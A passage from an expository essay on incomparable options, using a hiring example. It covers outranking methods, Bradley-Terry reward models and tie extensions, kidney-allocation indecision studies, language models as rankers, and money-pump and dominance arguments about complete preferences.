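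Computing time is no longer a good reason to prefer a single score. The obvious way to calculate PROMETHEE's flows is to compare every pair of options, but *PROMETHEE is Not Quadratic* (2016) gives an exact method, based on sorting, that can handle millions.

### Choosing from a partial order

An employer who receives a partial order still has to decide whom to interview. If there is only one vacancy, the safest first step is to remove every candidate whom another candidate beats. For a longer list, the employer can sort candidates into groups, but the result depends on how the software treats missing comparisons.

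*Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), which examines the platform France then used for university admissions, distinguishes *optimistic* from *pessimistic* reasoning about a partial order. Optimistic reasoning places every option as high as the known rankings allow, and pessimistic reasoning places it as low as they allow. With Ana-plus above Ana, and Ana and Ben above Cleo, the groups are:

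| Group | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ana-plus, Ben | Ana-plus |
| Second | Ana | Ana, Ben |
| Third | Cleo | Cleo |

Ben gets one of two first-round interviews under the optimistic rule but not under the pessimistic one. If the employer had recorded Ana and Ben as tied, both rules would put him in the second group, since Ana-plus is better than Ana. The paper explains the difference by treating indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of it. That description fits applicants who haven't finished thinking about their choices. But an employer who has studied Ana and Ben and found neither better does have information, and the optimistic rule reflects that information better.

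Other tools try to show users why options are incomparable. In *Assessing and Visualizing Incomparabilities by using an Outranking Method*, Pastijn and Van Utterbeeck discuss buying military equipment with PROMETHEE, where software plots the options on a plane called GAIA. Options with different strengths lie in different directions, so a buyer can see whether, say, price and range make two of them incomparable. The table of scores already shows this for Ana and Ben. A plot is more helpful when there are twelve attributes and the user can't see the pattern in the numbers.

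Users often want a number as well. *Electre-Score* (2019) uses outranking to give each option a range of scores by comparing it with sets of reference profiles. A range is more cautious than a single score, but as shown earlier, no set of intervals, read in the usual way, can represent Ana, Ana-plus, Ben and Ben-plus together.

Another method samples many weightings and reports how often each candidate comes out ahead. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) combines this technique with PROMETHEE. For weighted sums with weights spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, Ana beats Ben in 50% of samples and Ana-plus beats him in 56%. These percentages describe the weights accurately, and the employer can use them to see how close a case is. But if the employer hires whoever wins more than half the samples, Ana-plus gets the job because of four extra orders a week, as she would have with a single weight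 of 0.5.

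## Can a model trained on people's choices learn that a choice was hard?

An employer who can't state a weight, or even a range of weights, can let software estimate one from past decisions. Recruiters choose the better applicant from each of many pairs, and a model finds the scores that best explain their choices. Developers of language models similarly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choices.

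The standard formula is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate a positive number, a strength. If Ana's strength is *a* and Ben's is *b*, then

chance that a recruiter chooses Ana over Ben = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose 90 out of 100 recruiters choose Ana over Cleo, and 90 out of 100 choose Ben over Cleo. If Cleo's strength is fixed at 1, Ana and Ben each get a strength of 9, because 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9. The model then predicts an even split between Ana and Ben, although nobody has compared them.

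To score new applicants too, software usually calculates strength from a candidate's attributes. At *w* = 0.5, Ana's and Ben's totals are both 2 points above Cleo's. If a 2-point lead makes a candidate nine times as strong, each point multiplies strength by 3. The software can then estimate *w* by finding the weight that makes the recorded choices most likely. If recruiters split evenly between Ana and Ben, the estimate is 0.5, the only weight at which their totals match. That weight treats 50 orders as equal to one rating point, even if every recruiter picked arbitrarily.

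### What an even split can mean

Recruiters could split evenly between Ana and Ben for several reasons. The reason affects how the same recruiters would answer if they were asked again, or if Ana-plus replaced Ana.

| Why recruiters split evenly | The same recruiters answer again | Ana becomes Ana-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben are exactly equal, and recruiters can see it | Answers vary | Nearly everyone chooses Ana-plus |
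| Ana and Ben are close, and recruiters make errors | Answers vary | Her share rises slightly |
| Half the recruiters use a weight of 0.4 and half use 0.6 | Answers stay the same | The split stays even |
| Neither is better, and recruiters pick arbitrarily | Answers vary, unless people stick to their first pick | The split stays even |

If the record contains one answer from each recruiter and no slightly improved candidates, it can't separate these explanations.

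Even with both checks, errors are hard to distinguish from arbitrary picking. In the example, Ana-plus's 0.1-point lead over Ben raises her predicted share only from 50% to 52.7%, and it would take about 2,600 choices to detect the difference reliably. Comparing Ana-plus with Ana is more informative. The model again predicts 52.7%, because the lead is the same size, but recruiters who can see that Ana-plus dominates will choose her every time.

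Suppose they do, and split evenly on the other two pairs, with 100 choices for each pair. Eliaz and Ok's test would class this pattern as indecision. A Bradley-Terry model can't match all three results. With no restrictions on the candidates' strengths, its best fit predicts that 68% will choose Ana-plus over Ben, where 50% did, and that 82% will choose Ana-plus over Ana, where everyone did. A developer who checks each pair will notice the poor fit, but one who looks only at overall accuracy may not. The poor fit doesn't prove that Ana and Ben are an unranked pair, because recruiters may simply make more errors when candidates are very different, as epistemicists would expect.

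### Why more choices don't help

The model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of a hard case, because Wang's objection to such measures applies here too. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 50/50 for Ana and Ben, and also for Ana and an identical twin.

A model's uncertainty about its weights also looks more like a weight range, but it shrinks as data accumulate. After 100 evenly split choices between Ana and Ben, a 95% interval for *w* runs from about 0.46 to 0.54. After 10,000, it runs from about 0.496 to 0.504. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, the extra choices have narrowed the model's estimate around a precise weight that nobody holds. An ensemble of models trained on these choices would also converge on 0.5, so Wang's unanimity rule would stop detecting the hard case unless developers kept the models' weights apart.

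Wang objects to choice data more generally. Someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the two cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon after further thought. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. Wang concludes that a system trained on such records can't reliably learn what people value, because when a choice was hard, there was no preference to reveal.

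Forcing people to choose can also make them look careless. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences and can either act or leave the decision to that person. Someone who must choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will treat the reversal as a sign of limited rationality. In the paper's model, the robot always leaves decisions to a fully rational person, but it leaves them to a less rational person only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what she wants. Recruiters who reverse themselves on Ana and Ben might similarly lose influence over a hiring system, even though they have made no mistake.

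An obvious remedy is to let people say that two options are incommensurable. Wang accepts that this could work in principle, given enough good data, but doubts that it is practical. People would have to distinguish incommensurability, an unfamiliar idea, from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful thought. A small group of trained experts could do it, but they wouldn't represent everyone else.

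He may be asking too much of respondents. A recruiter who has never heard of incommensurability can still say whether Ana is better than Ben, whether Ana-plus is better than Ben, and whether Ana-plus is better than Ana. Researchers can then use the small-improvement test to infer incommensurability from the answers. Messerli and Reuter's participants managed to answer questions like these, but many denied that the improved option was better than the original, so their answers would give a noisy label.

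### Adding a "tie" answer

Statisticians have long had ways to include ties. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1967, and Roger Davidson did so in a different way in 1970. Rao and Kupper make it harder for either candidate to win:

chance of choosing Ana = *a* / (*a* + *θb*)

chance of choosing Ben = *b* / (*b* + *θa*)

The rest of the probability goes to a tie. If *θ* is 1 there are no ties and the original model returns, and a larger *θ* makes ties more common. In effect, a recruiter compares the two scores with some random error and names a winner only if the difference exceeds a fixed margin. Davidson instead adds a third term to the denominator:

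chance of choosing Ana = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*))

chance of a tie = *ν*√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*))

How the model treats ties affects what it learns. Suppose 20 of 100 recruiters choose Ana, 10 choose Ben and 70 answer "tie". Different ways of treating those ties can lead to different predictions of how recruiters would split if they had to choose.

| Treatment of the 70 ties | Predicted share choosing Ana |
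|---|---|
| Count each as half a vote for Ana and half for Ben | 55% |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 60% |
| Davidson's model, or leaving the ties out | 67% |

In 2024 Jinsong Liu, Dongdong Ge and Ruihao Zhu applied models of this kind to language-model training in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, report that this work found that ignoring ties makes learning worse, and their own simulations suggest the same. This is an early result, and it concerns how well a model learns a score, not whether a score can represent the options.

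In both extensions, ties are most likely when the two strengths are equal, so the more often recruiters answer "tie" about Ana and Ben, the closer the model's estimates of their strengths. But some of those recruiters may have found the candidates equally good, while others were torn between them. Both models also base their tie predictions on the margin between the strengths. At *w* = 0.5, Ana-plus leads both Ana and Ben by 0.1, so each model predicts ties equally often for the two pairs, although only the comparison with Ben is hard.

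### What people mean by a coin flip

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how people use the option not to choose. They described two patients by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants, and asked who should get the only available kidney. Sixty-two people answered 15 of these questions and could reply "flip a coin". Another 60 answered the same questions but had to choose a patient. For each question, the majority patient is the one who received more votes.

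| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that could flip | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Group that had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |

People who could flip a coin did so in 30% of their answers. The majority patients received 83% of the votes from people who had to choose. If people who flipped a coin would otherwise have chosen at random, splitting the coin flips equally should reproduce that figure, but it gives 77%. Leaving the coin flips out gives 89%. McElfresh and colleagues reject both ways of handling the coin flips (p < 0.01). If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the majority patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose.

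So when people who would rather flip a coin have to choose, they don't just choose at random. One of the paper's examples suggests why. Two patients are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most people who were allowed to flip a coin did that instead. They could see a difference but apparently didn't think it should decide who gets a kidney. This is very unlike being torn between Ana and Ben, and closer to a recruiter's reaction to four extra orders a week, but people could answer "flip a coin" in either case.

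In a second study, 132 people in two groups each judged 40 pairs of patients. The team compared models of why people flip coins, fitting each model to half of a person's answers and testing it on the other half. They left out the 26 people who never flipped, and the table shows which model fitted each of the remaining 106 best.

| Model | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are too close in value | 29 |
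| Both patients have a high value | 22 |
| The patients are very far apart in value | 11 |
| Neither patient has a high enough value | 8 |
| Neither patient dominates the other | 0 |
| Standard model or random answers | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 |

No single explanation works for everyone. The neural network fitted some people very well and others badly. Despite its impressive total, its typical result on new answers was slightly worse than the random model's. Dominance allows no trade-offs, and most people will make some, so the dominance model's failure doesn't show that people never face unranked pairs. The other explanations for flipping all give each patient a single value, so the study didn't test anything like a weight range. McElfresh and colleagues also equate closeness in value with Chang's parity, but on Chang's account two options on a par can be very different, and the difference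 between them isn't zero.

Other researchers have asked people the same kidney questions repeatedly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports answers from ten sessions. It compares controversial questions, on which less than 75% of participants agreed, with uncontroversial ones, on which more than 90% did. Some people changed their answers, and the paper warns that a system built on a single round of answers could misrepresent their values. The title of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gives two possible explanations for unstable answers. Another is that people pick arbitrarily in hard cases. Someone may pick one patient in March and the other in April without having changed her values or made an error.

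Interviews give a better sense of what people go through. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependant and would live 10 more years, and a patient who had no dependants and would live 20. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the study's 20 transcripts, each of which covered three comparisons. In 8 of those 18, the signs appeared in at least two comparisons. But Flanigan and Si counted hedging and self-correction as signs, and people do both in ordinary speech.

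### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si build a model that distinguishes being torn from not caring. It assumes that a person has several priorities, each of which would alone give a complete ranking of the options. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately instead of immediately subtracting one total from the other. In their example of *indifference*, a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and no priority gives much support to either option. In their example of *conflict*, it will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, and both options have strong support.

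The calculation is simple when each priority concerns one attribute. Suppose productivity and team spirit run from 0 to 1 and have weights of 0.5. Ana leads Ben by 0.4 on productivity, which gives 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, in her favour. Ben gets 0.2 for team spirit. Two thresholds then determine the result:

- If the total evidence is below the first threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If the total is high enough but the difference between the sides is less than a set share of it, the person is in conflict.
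- Otherwise, the person prefers the side with more evidence.

With 0.005 as the first threshold and a fifth as the required share, the results are:

| Pair | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.20 | 0.20 | Conflict |
| Ana-plus and Ben | 0.21 | 0.20 | Conflict |
| Ana-plus and Ana | 0.01 | 0 | Ana-plus preferred |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.25 | 0.05 | Ana preferred |
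| Ana and an identical twin | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

This passes the small-improvement test because Ana is preferred to someone who leads her on the other attribute only if the evidence for her is at least 1.5 times the evidence against her. That is the same as requiring her to have the higher total at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so in this simple case Flanigan and Si's rule for conflict is equivalent to a weight range.

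The first threshold must be chosen carefully. Flanigan and Si set it to 0.25 in some of their simulations, and at that level the model would be indifferent between Ana-plus and Ana. It would even be indifferent between Ben and Cleo, although Ben dominates Cleo, because their evidence totals only 0.2.

Flanigan and Si prove that if both thresholds are zero, and a case can be evaluated on each priority without regard to other cases, their model reduces to the family of score-based models that includes Bradley-Terry. The model then no longer represents conflict, so it can't distinguish a person who is torn from one whose answers are noisy.

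Some priorities apply to several decisions taken together. An employer with two vacancies may want one very productive person and one very good colleague, so whether Ana or Ben should get the first job depends on who gets the second. Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority's support for the two options balances exactly across the possible other decisions, pairwise choices carry no information about how much that priority matters. In their example, someone handing out two goods gives equal shares a weight of 0.9 and favouring family a weight of 0.1. The learner learns only the concern for family and gives both goods to the relative. Its loss is 0.85, close to the worst possible loss of 0.9.

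### What forced answers cost a simulated learner

Flanigan and Si then simulated 40 people with known priorities, using randomly drawn weights, to test how well a model could recover those priorities. Each decision involved five candidates with five attributes. The learner selected the questions predicted to be most informative.

In one set of simulations, the learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model and required an answer every time. The simulated people answered according to that model unless they were conflicted or indifferent, in which case they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or chose the candidate most similar to themselves. The error in the estimated weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The effect on decisions depends on how one measures it. The table shows how much value was lost by using the learned rule, as a share of the gap between the best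 and worst choices available.

| How people settled cases they couldn't decide | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The low average losses fit Dawes's finding that inexact weights usually predict well. An employer who cares only about the average quality of hires could accept forced answers, even if recruiters pick at random when they can't decide. Recruiters who favour people like themselves are a bigger problem, because the model learns their bias as if it were a judgement about the job.

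These losses don't measure everything that forced answers remove. Flanigan and Si calculate them from one set of true weights for each person, and at *w* = 0.5 choosing Ana over Ben produces no loss. The calculation therefore doesn't include any loss from the model reporting a clear preference where the person had none. Flanigan and Si argue separately that forced answers give a choice made in conflict the same authority as a considered judgement.

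In another set of simulations, people could report their indecision, and this saved many questions. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports brought the total error in its weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. By 100 questions the error was 0.014. A learner that received only forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A learner that discarded every indecisive answer had an error of 0.34. (The largest possible error is 2.)

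In the example of Ana and Ben, the learner can infer more from a report of conflict than from a forced choice. Suppose the learner knows that the required share is a fifth, and a recruiter reports conflict. If there is no noise, the recruiter's central weight on productivity must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out four fifths of the possible range. If the recruiter is forced to choose and answers "Ana", the learner can infer only that the weight is probably above 0.5.

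The learner did almost as well when it had to estimate the thresholds too. Forced answers worked better only when thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything. Surprisingly, it made almost no difference whether people distinguished conflict from indifference or gave a single answer for both. This partly answers Wang's worry about labels, because a learner that only needs the weights can use "I can't decide" for both. But to report which pairs are unranked, it must still infer whether a person is conflicted or indifferent from its estimates of the weights and thresholds.

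These simulations had no human participants, and Flanigan and Si give two reasons why the results may be too favourable. They assume that people report indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but real recruiters might report indecision to avoid thinking. The learner also chose its own questions, and the advantage may be smaller with a fixed or random set.

### Language models as rankers

An employer can also ask an existing language model which applicant is better, instead of training its own model. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, including writing about hard choices, so one might expect their answers to be less decisive when people would find the choice hard.

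Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this by giving kidney questions from the earlier studies to nine models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they had that option. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less often than people. The models also rarely chose statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" when these replaced the coin flip.

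When the models did choose, their choices also varied less than people's. In 14 questions without a coin-flip option, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time. The eight models in the published comparison, each asked the questions 60 times, did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. In another experiment with 28 pairs, both DeepSeek models gave age strict priority, always favouring the younger patient whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. People sometimes preferred an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

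The team then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions from McElfresh and colleagues' data. None of the models had expressed indecision before the training, and afterwards they often did. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because people differ in what makes them hesitate, and the models learned from the pooled answers of 132 people without knowing whose answer they were predicting. Even so, the models learned that people sometimes flip coins, but not how to predict reliably when they do.

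The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even a model that does hesitate may not have recognised a hard case. Wang points out that a language model can write that a choice is hard, but he regards this as predicting how people tend to respond rather than weighing the options.

An employer who wants to use a language model to screen applicants could give it the small-improvement test directly. The model would compare Ana with Ben, Ana-plus with Ben, and Ana-plus with Ana, with each pair presented in both orders and "neither is better" allowed as an answer. If it answers "neither" for the first two pairs and chooses Ana-plus in the third, its answers are consistent with Ana and Ben being unranked. If it answers "neither" for all three, it may only have learned to avoid choosing.

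## Is it irrational to leave candidates unranked?

An employer who accepts that Ana and Ben are unranked may hire either of them. The best-known argument for a complete ranking is that this freedom can lead to a loss that a rational employer would avoid.

A hiring committee has provisionally chosen Ana-plus for its one vacancy. Any candidate it drops will take a job elsewhere.

1. On Monday, a recruiter offers the committee Ben in place of Ana-plus. Neither is better, so the committee may accept, and it does.
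2. On Wednesday, the recruiter offers Ana in place of Ben. Again neither is better, and again the committee accepts.

The committee now has Ana, when it could have kept Ana-plus by doing nothing. More swaps can make the loss larger. If every weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, four swaps between unranked candidates can take the committee from Ana-plus, who handles 184 orders a week, to someone with the same team spirit who handles 126. (The candidates in between are Ben, someone with 7.7 and 4, and someone with 5 and 5.9.)

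Both swaps depend on the assumption that the committee may accept a new candidate whenever its present one isn't better. This rule is safe if the ranking is complete and transitive, because each new candidate is then at least as good as the last, and the final candidate is at least as good as the first. If Ben were exactly as good as Ana-plus, he would be better than Ana, and the committee would refuse the second swap.

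Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*, because in the usual version a trader charges for the swaps. Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He requires the victim to know all the offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be irrational.

If "better" is merely vague, however, at least one of the two swaps is a mistake at any exact weight. The first is a mistake if *w* is above about 0.488, and the second is a mistake if *w* is below 0.5. Someone who shares Broome's view can say that the committee certainly made a mistake, though there may be no fact about which swap it was. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) draws a similar distinction for a person torn between law and the clarinet, whose preferences could be either incomplete or indeterminate. The replies below are for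 people who think that neither swap was to a worse candidate.

### Remembering, planning and refusing

The simplest reply is that the committee should remember whom it has given up and never accept anyone worse. It can still swap Ana-plus for Ben on Monday, but it must refuse to swap Ben for Ana on Wednesday. This requires some record-keeping, and it means that two committees facing the same choice may have to act differently. A committee that had Ben from the start can swap him for Ana, but one that gave up Ana-plus to get him cannot.

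Gustafsson would reject this rule. Under his principle of *Decision-Tree Separability*, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. By Wednesday Ana-plus is no longer available, and it is hard to see why having lost her should affect a choice between two other people.

But worrying about sunk costs is usually a mistake because it leads people to choose something worse, such as finishing a bad meal because they have paid for it. A committee that keeps Ben isn't choosing anyone worse. If the candidates don't settle the matter, the committee can let the past settle it without losing anything it cares about. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that may be false. Separability is the most doubtful assumption here.

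The committee could instead decide on Monday where it wants to end up, and stick to that plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, recommends this even to someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions on a pizza. Sticking to the plan may require that person to refuse a topping they prefer. The committee has an easier task, because it can take Ben and keep him without ever turning down a better candidate.

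Gustafsson examines six versions of plan-following and rejects them all. He argues that acting against your own preference is irrational, and that if you have to change your preferences to avoid a loss, the original ones were at fault. Neither objection applies to a committee that keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson calls this the *Conservative Approach* and objects that departing from the plan wouldn't be irrational either. That may be true, but the committee can still avoid the loss by keeping to its plan, whether or not doing so is rationally required.

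A third reply is to refuse any swap that completes a loss, on the grounds that "Ana, after giving up Ana-plus" is a worse result than "Ana". Gustafsson objects that if people may redescribe results however they like, any series of choices will count as rational. This is a good objection to the redescription, but the committee can remember giving up Ana-plus without claiming that this makes Ana a worse result.

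Refusing every swap between unranked candidates is simpler still, but it can leave the committee with a worse candidate than it could have had. Suppose the committee has Ana and knows that it could swap her for Ben, and then Ben for Ana-plus. It refuses the first swap, so it never gets Ana-plus, who is better than Ana. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents*, a LessWrong post about agents with incomplete preferences, accepts that a "myopic veto rule" leads to losses of this kind. Under that rule, an agent turns down any option that at least one of its utility functions ranks below what it already has.

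### Offers that force a loss

Nothing forces the committee to accept both swaps, so Gustafsson first argues that Monday's swap was itself a mistake. If accepting both swaps is irrational, he reasons, at least one of the two choices must be irrational, and by separability it can't be Wednesday's. Monday's swap would be irrational even if the committee later refused Ana, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what actually happens afterwards. He concludes that, as a precaution, the committee shouldn't choose a path that might end worse than the alternative and can't end better.

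A cautious committee therefore keeps Ana-plus on Monday. But Gustafsson then constructs a series of offers in which caution causes the loss. A hiring version uses Ben-plus and Ana-minus, who is Ana with productivity 8.8. Every version of Ana is unranked against both versions of Ben. The committee starts with Ana-plus, knows the whole series in advance, and can accept only one offer.

| Offer | If the committee accepts | If it refuses |
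|---|---|---|
| First | It gets Ana | It hears the second offer |
| Second | It gets Ana-minus | It hears the third offer |
| Third | It gets Ben-plus | It hears the fourth offer |
| Fourth | It gets Ben | It keeps Ana-plus |

The committee reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer it might choose either Ben or Ana-plus, since they are unranked.
- Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with Ben, who is worse than Ben-plus, and couldn't bring anyone better than Ben-plus. Caution requires it to accept Ben-plus.
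- The second offer is then really a choice between Ana-minus and Ben-plus, and the committee might choose either.
- Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with Ana-minus, who is worse than Ana, and couldn't bring anyone better than Ana. Caution requires it to accept Ana.

So the committee immediately gives up Ana-plus for Ana, even though it could have kept Ana-plus by refusing all four offers. This argument is much better than the first because each step is now either required or a choice the committee can't rule out.

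However, a committee that remembers the options it has refused can still escape. If it turns down Ben-plus at the third offer, it can't accept Ben at the fourth, because he is worse than someone it has refused. It keeps Ana-plus instead, so it no longer has reason to fear refusing the earlier offers. Gustafsson's argument works only if separability rules out this kind of memory.

The argument also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a loss in one possible situation. Gustafsson doesn't claim that anyone is likely to receive such offers. People's preferences seem to be incomplete in practice. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which choices that didn't fit standard expected utility theory often couldn't fit flexible models of complete preferences either. This is evidence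 about how people choose, and Gustafsson can reply that they are choosing irrationally.

### Unbeaten candidates and best ones

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a good choice. An *optimal* candidate is at least as good as every other. A *maximal* candidate is one nobody else is better than. The same candidates meet both standards in a complete ranking, but not necessarily in a partial order. If Ana-plus, Ana, Ben and Cleo apply, nobody is optimal, because neither Ana-plus nor Ben is at least as good as the other. But both are maximal.

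If rationality required choosing an optimal candidate, the employer couldn't rationally hire anyone, even though hiring Ana-plus would be much better than leaving the job empty. Sen used the example of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. Either haystack would have been a maximal choice, but starving was worse than both.

The maximal standard also gives the employer a reasoned shortlist, here Ana-plus and Ben. For every applicant left off, the employer can name someone on the list who is better. Ana-plus is better than both Ana and Cleo. This works in any finite pool with a transitive order, because every beaten applicant is worse than someone unbeaten. The employer doesn't need to claim that Ana-plus is better than Ben or equal to him.

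The committee can apply the same standard to whole plans. Its two swaps can leave it with Ana-plus, Ben or Ana. Only the first two outcomes are maximal, so on Monday it already has a reason to avoid ending with Ana. The committee and Gustafsson disagree about whether that reason still counts on Wednesday.

### Taking the sugar

Even an employer who never swaps candidates faces a puzzle about risk. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) considers people who have no preference between two things, such as hiring Ana and hiring Ben, and still have none after "mild sweetening", a small improvement to either one. Suppose an employer has to choose one of two sealed envelopes and hire the person named inside. A coin toss decided which name went in which envelope. Choosing the second envelope also pays for some training, which would turn Ana into Ana-plus or Ben into Ben-plus.

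| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain envelope | Ana | Ben |
| Sweetened envelope | Ben-plus | Ana-plus |

If the employer judges the envelopes by the chances they offer, the sweetened one is better, because both give an even chance of each person and the sweetened one improves whoever is inside. But the employer could also compare the envelopes separately for each result of the coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between Ana and Ben-plus, and neither is better. If it landed tails, the choice is between Ben and Ana-plus, and again neither is better. An employer who knew how the coin had landed would have no preference in either case, so it may seem that the employer can't be required to prefer the sweetened envelope now.

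Hare favours taking the sugar. The sweetened envelope's average is also 0.1 higher at every weight, because each kind of improvement has a 50% chance of occurring. At *w* = 0.4, the plain envelope averages 6.4 and the sweetened one 6.5. At *w* = 0.6, the averages are 6.6 and 6.7. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, refines Hare's approach by considering every coherent way to complete a partial ranking. The sweetened envelope offers better chances under all six total orders that fit these four candidates.

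The case for choosing the sweetened envelope is also easy to see when the choice is repeated. An employer who always chose the plain envelope for 100 vacancies would hire about 50 people like Ana and 50 like Ben. One who always chose the sweetened envelope would hire about 50 like Ana-plus and 50 like Ben-plus. Defenders of the column-by-column principle can reply that this shows only what to do in a long series, and that in a single choice, someone who takes the plain envelope never ends up with a candidate worse than the one in the other envelope.

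An employer can leave the pair unranked and give up one of the principles instead, so the puzzle doesn't prove that every pair has an order. But it makes choosing a decision theory harder. The philosopher Ryan Doody argues in *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2021) that no decision theory for preferences with unranked options can satisfy several independently plausible constraints at once.

### The dominance argument

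Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, extend this puzzle into an argument against many kinds of unranked pair. They later gave the paper the title *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. The argument has two main principles:

- *Negative Dominance*: one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's.
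- *Personal Good*: if a gamble gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, it is better overall.

Negative Dominance is weaker than the column-by-column principle because it also compares results across different columns. It allows the sweetened envelope to be better, since Ana-plus is better than Ana.

Suppose that an artist's life is neither better nor worse than a banker's for the person who lives it, and that a slightly higher salary for the artist wouldn't change this. A coin toss will decide the careers of Patricia and Paul.

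| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Patricia is an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia is a banker, Paul an artist |
| Second gamble | Both are artists with a higher salary | Both are bankers |

Each person has an even chance of either career in both gambles, but the second gamble pays an artist more. By Personal Good, the second gamble is better. Yet it results in either two slightly richer artists or two bankers, and neither seems better overall than the artist and banker that result from the first gamble either way. By Negative Dominance, the second gamble isn't better. So the two principles can't both be true if such lives are unranked.

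A natural objection is that two slightly richer artists *are* better than an artist and a banker, because Patricia gains and Paul's life is no worse. Tarsney and colleagues answer that this rule leads in a circle. Suppose bankers can get a raise too, and consider four outcomes:

1. Patricia is an artist with a raise, and Paul is a banker.
2. Patricia is an artist, and Paul is an artist with a raise.
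3. Patricia is a banker with a raise, and Paul is an artist.
4. Patricia is a banker, and Paul is a banker with a raise.

Each of the first three outcomes is better than the next for one person and no worse for the other. But the fourth is better than the first in the same way, so the rule would make each outcome better than itself.

The argument also applies to conflicts between values such as total welfare and equality, and to comparisons between larger and smaller populations. It needs further assumptions, mainly that if two lives are unranked, so are two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives one person has.

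Tarsney and colleagues think that someone who wants to keep unranked pairs should give up Negative Dominance. An employer who uses a range of weights has already given it up. Suppose a company must fill one post at each of two warehouses. The first gamble always sends someone like Ana to one and someone like Ben to the other. The second has an even chance of sending two people like Ana-plus or two like Ben.

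| Combined total for both posts | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 12.80 | 13.20 |
| Two like Ana-plus | 12.16 | 14.24 |
| Two like Ben | 13.60 | 12.40 |
| Even chance of either matching pair | 12.88 | 13.32 |

A matching pair of people like Ben is better than Ana and Ben at *w* = 0.4 and worse at 0.6, while the reverse is true of a pair like Ana-plus. The gamble between the two pairs is better than Ana and Ben at both weights. Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing Negative Dominance with a principle that requires only that the gamble have some better result at each weight, even if it isn't the same result. This principle particularly suits people who think "better" is vague.

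Giving up Negative Dominance is harder for someone who, like Raz, thinks the options are incomparable. They can still say that the second gamble is better because it gives each individual better prospects. But they can no longer defend the column-by-column principle in Hare's puzzle, because anyone who accepts that principle must accept Negative Dominance too.

One could also reject Personal Good. An egalitarian might do so because it ignores whether people end up equal, a reason unrelated to unranked pairs. The two principles also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible results, even if the ranking of outcomes is complete. At least one of them therefore isn't always true, which makes them a weaker basis for an argument against unranked pairs.

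### Acting as if the ranking were complete

The dominance argument is directly about which outcomes are better, whereas the money-pump argument is about what a rational agent may prefer, and its conclusion doesn't have to apply to the candidates' value.

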